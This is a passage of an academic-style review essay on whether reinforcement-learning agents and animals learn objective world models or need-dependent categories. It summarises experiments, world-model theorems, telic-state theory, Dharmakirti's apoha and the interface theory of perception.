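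Putting extra weight on two rare events, picking up the key and opening the door, did raise success, to 79%. A model was trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. Its planner never predicted that the door would open, and the agent never reached the goal.

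### What reward alone taught an agent in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that learned to play Crafter without redrawing or predicting its observations. Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the policy directly and trains a value function alongside it. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

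Naderi and colleagues edited one feature of a situation at a time, rather than using a probe, and checked how the agent's value estimate changed. In 9,473 situations they varied whether water was in view, whether the agent was thirsty, and whether its health was low. If the agent has learned what water does, seeing water should raise its value estimate most when it is both thirsty and low on health. This held in 82% of the situations, and the equivalent test for food succeeded in 83%. An agent whose estimates were ordered at random would pass at most a quarter of the time.

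The value function also reflected rules about tools. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and in 96% of cases the agent valued having both above every combination that lacked one of them. The figure was 88% for iron and the stone pickaxe it requires. In 99% of cases the agent valued a ripe plant, which it could eat, above an unripe one.

So an agent can learn facts about its world from reward alone. These facts concern its needs, and the agent values the same pool of water differently as its thirst changes, much as homeostatic theories of reward predict. But we learn little from the experiment about how an agent forms categories. The agent received symbols instead of images, so the designers had already separated water from grass and ripe plants from unripe ones, and the agent had to learn what these categories were worth. Naderi and colleagues also examined only one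 training run, and they didn't test what the agent ignored.

The agent had no memory, so it learned to use the contents of its inventory as a shortcut for judging how much reward was left to collect. Giving it the inventory from late in a game lowered its value estimate in 89% of pairs of situations, whether the rest of the scene came from early or late in the game. As a result, it typically valued stone less when it had the wooden pickaxe needed to mine stone. Its needs were also not quite what a designer would want, because losing health reduced its reward but walking into lava didn't, and 69% of episodes ended in lava. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped this.

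Learning from reward alone was slow. The agent they examined had trained for 10 billion steps, and after the first million it drank in only about 25% of episodes. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also indicates how much signals other than reward contribute in Crafter. A Dreamer-type agent with neither image reconstruction nor a substitute for it scored 3.2%, while DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, scored 14.5%. When the agent learned to predict its own internal description of the next observation, it scored 16.2%. Preventing reward prediction from shaping that agent's summary lowered its score only to 12.7%.

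### The same reward can produce different groups

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) found that two agents with the same reward in the same world may group situations differently. If needs alone determined an agent's categories, the groupings should be the same. The researchers trained two neural networks to reach a goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. The networks had the same layers up to their outputs, saw the same images and received the same reward. One learned by DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and the other by PPO. Both solved the maze.

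The DQN agent gave similar summaries to places that play the same role in mirror-image parts of the maze, even when their best moves were opposite. The PPO agent gave similar summaries to places with the same best move. A third agent, which gathered experience as PPO does but learned values, grouped places as the DQN agent did. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the difference came mainly from what each method trains the network to compute.

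Reward still limits which groupings an agent can use, since one that merged left turns with right turns and kept no other record of them would fail in the maze. But more than one grouping was good enough, and the learning method determined which one the agent used. The grouping may also affect how well the agent learns later. When the researchers moved agents from one Atari game to another, the DQN agents generally benefited more at first from what they had learned than the PPO agents did. However, the researchers tested only three games and didn't show that the grouping caused the benefit.

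### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can show that information is recoverable from an agent's summary, but not that the agent uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still told past from present tense in these models about 80% of the time, much as they did in models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word representations the models started with, but some remained in models trained without them. In an artificial version of the task, probes even detected a letter inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, which again fits the idea that agents discard things when capacity is limited.

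In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) adds that a probe may memorise its training data, and that even networks with random connections contain a good deal of recoverable information. A probe's score therefore means little without a comparison, such as an untrained network or the shuffled targets that Vakalis used. A low score can also mislead. In one of Vakalis's models, a variable scored below the threshold but still slightly improved the model's predictions.

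Information can also be present in a form that the agent can't use. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, compared four models on a task of pushing a block into place. The models' probe scores differed by at most 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The planner picked the actions that seemed to bring the model's summary of the situation closest to its summary of the goal. In the weakest model, the distance between summaries was a poor guide to real progress, even though a probe could read off the block's position. This mismatch can't explain the whole range of success rates, because a model that succeeded 64% of the time ranked random plans about as well as the best model did.

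Researchers can test whether a model uses a variable by changing how the model represents it. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained a probe to read the ball's position from the internal state of a model of the Atari game Breakout, then shifted that state along the probe's direction for the ball's position. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This is better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the ball's position, but larger shifts in almost any direction might change the predictions more, so a comparison with random directions would help.

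A variable gives an agent a category only if the agent treats different cases alike. We can tell from a photograph whether a berry is ripe, but the photograph doesn't group ripe berries together. Freed and colleagues and Halvagal and colleagues came closer to testing for categories by comparing similar summaries, which shows which situations the agent groups together. Naderi and colleagues edited situations, which shows which differences change the agent's estimates. All of these experiments took place in games or simulations, where the researchers usually knew in advance which variables mattered. This makes the results easy to interpret, but the researchers mostly tested for categories they could already name. If an agent sorted its world in an unfamiliar way, most of these tests could have missed it, whether the agent passed or failed.

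## Does pursuing many goals force a learner to model the world as it is?

Most agents in these experiments had a single reward, and an agent with one simple need can get by with a very partial model. But people pursue many goals, and a household robot would ideally carry out almost any instruction. Several theorems show that an agent competent at enough different goals must have an accurate model of how its environment changes. This seems to challenge the no-objectivity claim, because agents with very different needs might all end up with the same model. Whether they would also share the same categories depends on what the theorems assume.

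### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

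Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, object that Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than this. They draw on a critique by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who also proved a stronger version, the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. Under several strong assumptions, the original proof shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond the same way to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby count these fixed responses as a model. But the response could be the same for every state. For example, if a greenhouse's temperature is steadiest with the heater off, an unplugged heater is a good regulator and would therefore count as a model of the greenhouse.

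### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Richens and colleagues set out to prove something closer to what people thought the older theorem showed. Their environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal rather than a reward function, and its performance is measured by how often it achieves that goal.

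In the simplest goals, the agent must reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

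The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to some depth n, without assuming anything about the agent's internal workings, so it also covers model-free agents.

Suppose a cleaning robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. We can learn this number from the robot's behaviour alone. We tell the robot that it will push the closed door ten separate times, and that it can succeed in two ways. It can turn left first, in which case the door must open at most r times, or turn right first, in which case the door must open more than r times. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

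If r is 2, the door will open at most twice with probability 0.38 and more than twice with probability 0.62, so the robot should turn right. If r is 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it should turn left. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left between r = 2 and r = 3. With ten pushes, the switch happens there only if the chance of the door opening on each push is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more pushes would narrow that range.

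An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could turn either way when r is 2, because the worse choice's 0.38 chance of success is more than 60% of the better choice's 0.62. It would still have to bet correctly when r is 1 or 3, where one outcome is much more likely than the other.

From questions like these, Richens and colleagues construct an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P and prove that

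|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the stiff door, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. With a failure rate of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.2, but it falls back below 0.07 if the agent maintains that failure rate up to depth 1,001. So an agent that does badly at very long tasks, but still succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has to know a lot about its environment.

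The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened one time in a thousand, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could have an error of nearly 0.005, about five times the true probability, so it could behave as if the door never opened.

The theorem also requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, we can't usefully narrow down any transition probability from its behaviour, even if that behaviour is perfect. To choose the action most likely to open the door, a robot needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any of them is to work.

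The method was tested on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however long it was trained, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. But the model recovered from the agent still had a low average error, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth the agent could handle.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that this can't be right for agents that are good at many long tasks. But they say their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Similarly, a probe can recover information that an agent doesn't use. They also have to assume that the agent is competent in the real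 environment to show that the model is accurate. If we assume instead that the agent acts consistently with some model of its own, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

A complete set of transition probabilities can leave out causal knowledge, which we would ordinarily count as knowledge of the world. If a machine's light and hum always change together, an agent can predict both perfectly, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues contrast this with adapting to changed environments, which does require causal knowledge, according to earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt.

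### Agents that cannot see everything

Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, though the error bound is looser and the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two alternatives does at least half as well as the best agent, so we may learn nothing from its choices.

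Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "the door opens at most three times in ten" has 176 alternatives, one for each pattern of openings that satisfies it. The new proof, for agents that don't act at random, uses goals with just two alternatives, such as one success or s failures in a row. For the stiff door, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, and four have a probability of 0.24. A perfect agent would therefore choose the failures when s is 3 and the success when s is 4. Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

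The result for partial observability is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems to mean that a blind agent must know a world it has never seen. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times, even if it never notices doing so. Its only real decision is the bet it makes at the start. To bet well, it has to know the probability, because the goal refers to the true state of the door.

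This depends heavily on how we state the goals. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that can see its current state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose a robot works in two houses with identical hallways, and the charger is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the robot does well in both, something in its memory must differ between the houses by the time it reaches the hallway. Yamin and colleagues prove this in general, and show that the closer the agent is to optimal, the more clearly its memories must differ. But if the same actions are near-optimal in two environments for every goal the agent has, it can do equally well without telling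 them apart. They also prove that a memory good enough to predict the values of suitable test goals contains an approximate model of the environment. With too few test goals, only coarse features of the environment can be recovered.

### From values to a model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns how an agent would respond to particular, rather artificial goals. Letcher and colleagues instead start from the values an agent has learned and ask when only one model is consistent with them.

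For a goal g, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a, g) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

where M(s′, g) is the worth of arriving in s′. It consists of the reward for arriving plus the discounted value of continuing from there. If we know the agent's values, its policy and its rewards, the only unknowns are the probabilities P. Each goal gives one equation, and we can write all of them together as

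M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

M is now a table with one row for each goal and one column for each state. P(s, a) lists the unknown probabilities, and Q(s, a) lists the action's value for each goal.

This is the same problem as solving simultaneous equations at school, where finding two unknowns takes two equations and the second can't just repeat the first. M has full rank when the goals supply as many independent equations as there are states. Then at most one model can fit the agent's values exactly.

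In a maze, squares that are equally distant from one goal can differ in value for a second. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for reaching its goal, arriving at a square d steps from the goal is worth 0.9 to the power d. Squares B and C are both two steps from the charger, so arriving at either is worth 0.81 when the charger is the goal. B is one step from the front door and C is five, so when the door is the goal, arriving at B is worth 0.9 and arriving at C is worth about 0.59.

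| Goal | Worth of arriving at B | Worth of arriving at C |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Front door | 0.90 | 0.59 |

If the robot values turning left at 0.81 for reaching its charger, turning left could lead to either square. If it also values turning left at 0.90 for reaching the front door, turning left must lead to B. When every action has a definite result, we can work out that result from the values as long as no two states have identical columns in M. This can take far fewer goals than there are states.

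Suppose instead that turning left leads to B 70% of the time and to C 30% of the time. Turning left still has a value of 0.81 for the charger, but its value for the front door is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.807. If we know that only B and C are possible, we can work out the 70% from 0.807. With more possible results, we need more goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that if an action can lead to at most N known states, N − 1 goals with typical rewards are enough. If we don't know which N states are possible, 2N − 1 goals are enough.

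Letcher and colleagues also show that in an environment without chance, a single goal is enough to recover the environment for almost any reward function, which seems to contradict the earlier points about simple needs. The charger fails to separate B from C only because their values are exactly tied, and exact ties would practically never happen if we chose the reward for every square at random. But the agent's values then have to be accurate enough to tell nearly equal numbers apart, and the paper shows that an error of half the smallest gap can make recovery impossible. A learner with limited capacity would have little reason to store such tiny differences, so I expect this result to matter less for real learners than the number of goals does.

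When outcomes depend on chance, looking further ahead or considering a wider range of behaviour cannot replace having a variety of goals. For example, a lift might take the robot to one of three rooms, where it stays for good and earns 1, 2 or 3 per step. The probabilities of reaching the three rooms might be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, or they might be 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The average reward is 2 either way. Letcher and colleagues prove that in cases like this several models fit the values, even if we know the values for every policy and every discount factor. A second goal that rewards only the middle room would distinguish these two possibilities.

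To recover a model in practice, they introduce P-learning. In Q-learning, the environment is fixed and the agent adjusts its values until they agree with it. P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a candidate model. In the simplest version, the update is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(M P − Q)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and α sets the size of each step. If M has full rank, this settles on the same answer wherever it starts. Otherwise, whatever the goals leave undetermined keeps the value it had in the initial guess.

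### What agents with a few goals had learned

Letcher and colleagues tried this on agents that had learned to reach various cells in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided by walls. They recovered a model from each agent's values, used it to plan for goals the agent had never been trained on, and measured how well the plans worked in the real grid.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Plans for new goals |
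|---|---|---|
| Every move works | 1 | optimal |
| Half of all moves go 90° off course | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the last case, the theory for environments with chance guarantees success only with 68 goals, so 20 is surprisingly few. Letcher and colleagues made the other two results easier to get. In the version with one goal, they added a random amount to each cell's reward, which removes ties between equally distant cells. In the version where moves go off course, they supplied the recovery method with the fact that the agent could only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell.

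Letcher and colleagues also ran tests on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned to bring the fingertip to any of four positions. Their value estimates were only roughly right, but the model recovered from them was very accurate. The researchers then trained new policies inside the recovered model for three goals unlike the original four: reaching a point twice as far out, reaching a particular pair of joint angles, and making the joints turn at particular speeds. All the new policies did nearly as well as possible.

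No reward had depended on speed, but the values still contained information about it, because how soon the fingertip arrives depends on how fast the joints are turning. Across 42 network sizes, the agents that performed better also had more accurate implied models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. The planning results are better evidence than the low error, because the recovery method predicts the next state as the current state plus a correction. If little changes in a single step, its error would be fairly low even if it had learned nothing.

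The experiment most relevant to the question of needs used MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill. One agent learned to reach four positions, and another learned to reach four velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were nearly identical, although we would expect them to be quite different if needs determined an agent's model of how things move.

However, the models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. If their errors had been unrelated, the difference between the models would have been about as large as both errors combined. So they made nearly the same errors, and the world can't explain that part of their agreement. The shared errors probably came from what the set-ups had in common, such as the type of network, the training method and the method of recovery. Both models were fairly accurate, so I think the experiment still supports the idea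 that different goals can lead to the same model, but less strongly than the models' similarity suggests.

Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals tend to learn all the variables that depend on one another. This applies only to connected variables, such as position and velocity, which constantly affect each other. If the states also included the colour of some wallpaper that never affected any goal, two states that differed only in colour would have identical columns in M, and no method could tell from the agent's values which of the two would come next.

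### Accurate only where the goals reach

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to a real agent only if that agent is competent at every goal up to some depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't be this competent at goals of every depth if it chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone. Whatever failure rate below 1 we allow, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal.

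Small weaknesses compound over long tasks. If an agent manages some step 99% as often as the best agent, it will manage 100 such steps in a row only 37% as often, and 500 in a row less than 1% as often. So we can't get an arbitrarily accurate model out of such an agent by asking about ever deeper goals. For the stiff door, the limit on the error would be about 0.11 at depth 100 and 0.36 at depth 500, because the rising failure rate outweighs the benefit of greater depth. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which fixes the depth in advance.

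Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's choices are consistent with the transition's true probability. If they are, the transition is certified. For a certified transition, with a failure rate below one half, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

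For the stiff door, with a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.01, this bound limits the error to 0.007, compared with 0.065 for the bound of Richens and colleagues. If the failure rate is 0.1, the limits are 0.03 and 0.07. For very deep goals at a fixed failure rate, the older bound is tighter, because the second term of the new bound doesn't shrink as the depth grows.

We can infer much less about an agent's model from its behaviour on goals it fails to achieve. Lu and colleagues prove that we can always invent a false environment in which the agent's failures would count as competent behaviour. If a robot keeps walking into a wall, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it believes there is a door there or knows about the wall but is bad at planning.

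They illustrate this with a maze of 625 cells and an agent that had explored only part of it. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took a nearly optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. Certified transitions have low error partly because certification checks the agent's choices against the true probability. The maze is better evidence than that low error, because it shows an agent can be reliable in one part of its world and nearly useless in another.

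This brings back a version of the selection claim, in which an agent's goals affect where its model is accurate. An agent that often has to open doors may need an accurate model of keys but can get by with a poor one of pens. Its goals don't affect what an accurate model would contain, though. The chance that the stiff door opens is 0.3 for every agent, whatever its goals.

### Where the states come from

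Like the theory of value equivalence, all of these proofs start from a given set of states. Richens and colleagues include the states in their definition of an environment, and they define a world model as a set of probabilities for moving between them. Letcher and colleagues gave the agent a separate input for each cell in FourRooms, and the car's position and velocity in MountainCar. Their two agents agreed about how position and velocity change, but neither had to discover that these are good ways to describe a car on a hill.

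The berry example shows why this is a serious limitation. In its simplest version, if the states are "ripe" and "unripe", and the goals are ones like seeing at least six ripe berries among the next ten, an agent that is good at enough of these goals must know that half of all berries are ripe. But the states could instead be "odd" and "even", where an odd berry has an odd number of the features ripe, red and round. An agent that is good at enough of the corresponding goals must know that half of all berries are odd. The theorem applies equally to both pairs of states, and to every other way of dividing the berries into two groups. It implies that the agent will be right about the categories in which we state its goals, but not whether those categories are any good.

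The proofs require the next state to depend only on the current state and the action. If we left the battery level out of the cleaning robot's state, the robot's chance of stopping in the next minute would also depend on how long ago it last charged, and the theorems wouldn't apply. Facts about the world therefore rule out some ways of dividing it into states, whatever the agent needs. This supports objectivity, but only weakly, because many very different divisions can meet this requirement, as in the berry example.

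One possible reply is to describe the states as finely as we can, so that we don't have to choose between categories. An agent with an accurate model of the finest states would have all the information needed to predict how any coarser grouping behaves. But that applies equally to cups and to things within three metres of a path, so the model wouldn't favour either category. The agent would also need an enormous number of goals. The general guarantee for environments with chance requires as many goals as there are states, which is too many even for a robot with the tiny black-and-white camera.

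Adding goals also makes shared categories harder to explain. In Yamin and colleagues' analysis of which environments an agent can treat as the same, a new goal can only add differences that matter. A robot with new goals may have to start distinguishing cups that it used to treat alike, by their weight or by whether they can go in an oven. But using a category like "cup" means ignoring most of the differences between cups. To explain why different agents would share that category, we need a reason for them to ignore the same differences, and accurate transition probabilities don't supply one. Two robots could agree about what will happen to every object in a kitchen and still sort the objects differently, one by whether they hold water and the other by whether they fit in the dishwasher.

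## Do living things perceive what is there or what is useful to them?

If an accurate model doesn't determine which differences an agent should ignore, perhaps the agent's goals do. Some cognitive scientists hold that an animal forms a different set of states for each goal. Some evolutionary theorists go further and hold that natural selection shaped our senses to hide the truth and show us only what is useful.

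### States that come from goals

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start from experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions, such as a rat's run through a maze. Each policy makes some experiences more likely than others, so it produces a probability distribution over experiences. They define a goal as a preference ordering over these distributions. Distributions that the goal ranks equally make up one telic state (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose). If A ~ B means that goal g ranks A and B equally, the telic states are

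S_g = Δ(H) / ~

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, and the slash means dividing that set into groups of equally ranked members. Every goal therefore produces a partition.

Amir and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze that is hungry at some times and thirsty at others. Suppose it has three routes:

| Route | Chance of food | Chance of water |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 20% |
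| Middle | 70% | 60% |
| Right | 30% | 60% |

When the rat is hungry, the left and middle routes belong to one telic state and the right route to another. When it is thirsty, the middle and right routes share a telic state instead, even though the maze is the same.

Telic states can be much coarser than the groups that bisimulation produces, because they depend only on how desirable an experience is. Two junctions might be equally promising even though the food is to the left of one and to the right of the other. A rat that knew only its telic state couldn't tell which way to turn. Amir, Niv and Langdon accept that their grouping loses information and may not be optimal.

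The agent's limits also affect its telic states. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), a simulated agent wanders along a line for 30 steps, with the goal of ending in one region and avoiding another. It can change its policy only a little at a time. When the researchers moved the desired region slightly further away, the agent could not reach any policy that clearly favoured that region. Their algorithm then added an intermediate telic state as a stepping stone, which the agent would not have needed if it could change its policy more freely.

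### Dharmakīrti on ignoring differences

Telic states are meant to formalise Dharmakīrti's theory of concepts. He held that only particular things, such as the heat on your hand from this fire, are real. *Apoha* (Prueitt 2023) explains that he thought there were infinitely many ways to conceptualise each particular, because it differs from everything else. To act, a living being has to ignore most of these differences, and it can ignore those that don't affect its goal. Someone who is cold can ignore how one fire differs from another, because either will warm her, but she can't ignore how fires differ from things that won't.

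Dharmakīrti's theory of concepts is called *apoha*, or exclusion, because it holds that a concept picks out a group only by excluding everything else. Prueitt's dissertation, *Carving out Conventional Worlds*, adds that for Dharmakīrti, concepts guide successful activity even though they aren't ultimately real.

A cold person's goal doesn't determine which things will warm her, so the success of this activity needs explaining. Amir and colleagues similarly concede that, although agents construct telic states rather than discover them, the causal structure of the physical world constrains the construction. This view fits the selection claim well but gives little support to the no-objectivity claim.

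The theory also takes the possible observations and actions as given. A rat can't prefer routes that lead to food unless it can already tell food from other things. Amir, Niv and Langdon acknowledge this and suggest that older goals, acting through evolution, may have shaped what nervous systems detect. If so, we need to ask how evolution shapes the senses, as well as how a goal affects an animal that already has them.

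### What rats and people show

Amir and colleagues applied their theory to rats in a well-studied choice task. On each trial, a rat sniffed an odour and poked its nose into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour signalled sugar water in the left well, another in the right, and a third in either. At any time, one well gave a bigger drink or a shorter wait than the other, and these differences changed without warning from one block of trials to the next.

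They assumed that each rat's goal was to maximise a score:

score = [ β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left) ] / length

Here "big" is the number of big drinks, "short" the number of short waits, "right" the number of pokes to the right, and so on. For each rat, the researchers found the weights β that gave its actual behaviour the highest score, with the squared weights summing to one. They did the same for simulated rats that were given the same odours but chose at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights for drink size and waiting time (p < 0.01), but not for side. They also had higher scores (p < 0.0001). One rat reacted more slowly when its score was higher, and its reaction times had no clear relation to how long it had been doing the task.

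This is weak evidence that goals create states. Since the score is a weighted sum, the best weights are proportional to the differences in the brackets. A rat with three more big drinks than small ones and four more short waits than long ones per 100 steps, and no side preference, gets weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. So the analysis shows that the rats got big and quick drinks more often than chance, which suggests that they wanted them, but not that they grouped their experiences by this score. The researchers chose the three contrasts, and they didn't give the same rat different goals. The reaction times might be evidence of how a rat represents its situation, but they come from one animal.

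A better test is to keep what an animal sees the same and change its goal. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews several such experiments. In one, monkeys saw moving coloured dots and had to judge either their colour or their main direction of motion. Prefrontal cortex responses to the same dots depended on which judgement the monkeys had to make. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Their choices, and the activity in several cortical areas, reflected how useful each object was for the current goal, not just what it was.

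Both experiments support the selection claim. But the people in the scanner presumably still knew what the objects were, since they could judge the same objects again for a new purpose. A brain can have both a stable description of a log and a temporary estimate of its value as an anchor.

In a third experiment, people judged whether a blended image contained more of a face or more of a scene. They earned money for accuracy, plus a bonus whenever the correct answer was, for example, "face", regardless of what they had answered. Their answers and brain activity were still biased towards the category they hoped for. Wanting something seems to have had a different effect here. People still used the categories "face" and "scene", and the correct answer didn't depend on their wishes, but they applied the categories less accurately.

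### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The interface theory of perception*, compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps you delete or copy a file, but the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. In their view, physical objects are icons of this kind and space-time is the desktop. They argue that evolution shaped both to guide our behaviour, and that neither resembles objective reality.

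Some animals rely on crude cues to recognise what they need. Dragonflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised reflections, so they sometimes lay their eggs on oil slicks or shiny tombstones. Male jewel beetles look for the glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases of females. When people threw away beer bottles that looked similar, the males swarmed the bottles and ignored the females. These categories were good enough where the animals evolved. But we can call the behaviour a mistake only because there is a fact about which things are water and which are female beetles.

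The main evidence for the interface theory comes from simulated evolution. In a typical contest, animals compete for territories with 0 to 100 units of a resource. The payoff is highest at about 50 and falls on either side, as it might for salt, where both too little and too much are harmful. Each animal sees only four colours. A realist animal sees red up to 25, yellow up to 50, green up to 75 and blue above that. An interface animal sees one colour for the quantities with the best payoffs, a second for the next best, and so on, so a single colour can cover both low and high quantities. The realist can't choose well between yellow and green territories, because their payoffs are the same on average. In many versions of this game, interface strategies drove realists to extinction. Realists could compete only when the payoff kept rising or kept falling as the quantity increased.

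Justin Mark let perceptual strategies evolve. His robots collected cans from a grid where each square held between 0 and 10 cans. The payoffs for 0 through 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot's genes determined whether it saw each number of cans as red or green, so there were 2^11 = 2,048 possible strategies. After 500 generations, all the skilled robots saw one colour for squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for squares with 2 to 8.

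This division won because its two colours separate low payoffs from high ones. If every number of cans is equally common, the average payoff is 0.5 for one colour and 6.6 for the other. Dividing the squares into those with 0 to 5 cans and those with 6 to 10 would give averages of 4.8 and 3.8, which would help a robot very little.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that selection favours usefulness over truth, but the winning robots still perceived something true. If green means 2 to 8 cans, every green square has 2 to 8 cans, whether or not a robot wants them. The robots lost the order of the quantities, since 0 and 10 cans look the same to them, but kept a different fact that affected their payoff. The simulation is a clear example of selection favouring useful perception. It can't show that objects and space are only icons, because checking what the robots get wrong requires assuming a world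 of squares and cans.

### Truth under a tight budget

The result also depends on the robots having only two colours. With a third, a robot could see 0 to 1, 2 to 8, and 9 to 10 as different colours. This would preserve the order of the quantities, and the robot could do everything Mark's winners did. Hoffman (2016), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, limits the claim in this way, comparing truthful perceptions with perceptions "of equal complexity" that are tuned to fitness.

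*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky et al., 2026) shows the restriction's effect in a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The task is to name the left-hand digit. An agent that groups 00 with 01, and 10 with 11, has one bit of information about the world and can always answer correctly. An agent that merges 00 with 10 and keeps the other two states apart has 1.5 bits on average, but can be right at most 75% of the time. So an agent can do better with less information if that information is more relevant to its task. But as in the berry example, extra distinctions do no harm unless they take resources or crowd out useful ones. In Mark's simulation, preserving the order was a disadvantage only because it used up scarce colours.

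The "fitness beats truth" theorem of 2021 seems to rule out truthful perception more generally. As *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes it, a truth-first animal uses its senses to build the most likely model of the world, while a fitness-first animal uses the same information only to maximise its payoff. The fitness-first animal always drives the truth-first animal to extinction.

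This depends on whether the truth-first animal keeps track of its uncertainty. Suppose a mushroom is edible with probability 0.6 and poisonous with probability 0.4, and eating it is worth +1 if it is edible and −10 if it is poisonous. A truth-first animal that considers only the most likely state will eat the mushroom and lose 3.4 on average. A fitness-first animal will leave it. But an animal that kept both possibilities in mind, with accurate probabilities, could also work out that it should leave it. The truth-first animal loses because it discards its uncertainty, which accurate perception doesn't require. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* concludes that visual perception needs accurate models of the world, so that "fitness needs truth".

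### Perception with several uses

Mark's robots had only one payoff. In 2012 Hoffman and Singh had considered whether several payoffs would make perception more truthful. They saw no principled reason why they would, but left the question open until someone modelled it.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. A frog that evolved only to lay eggs might see very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both are bad for its eggs. But if the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, this frog will have trouble finding food.

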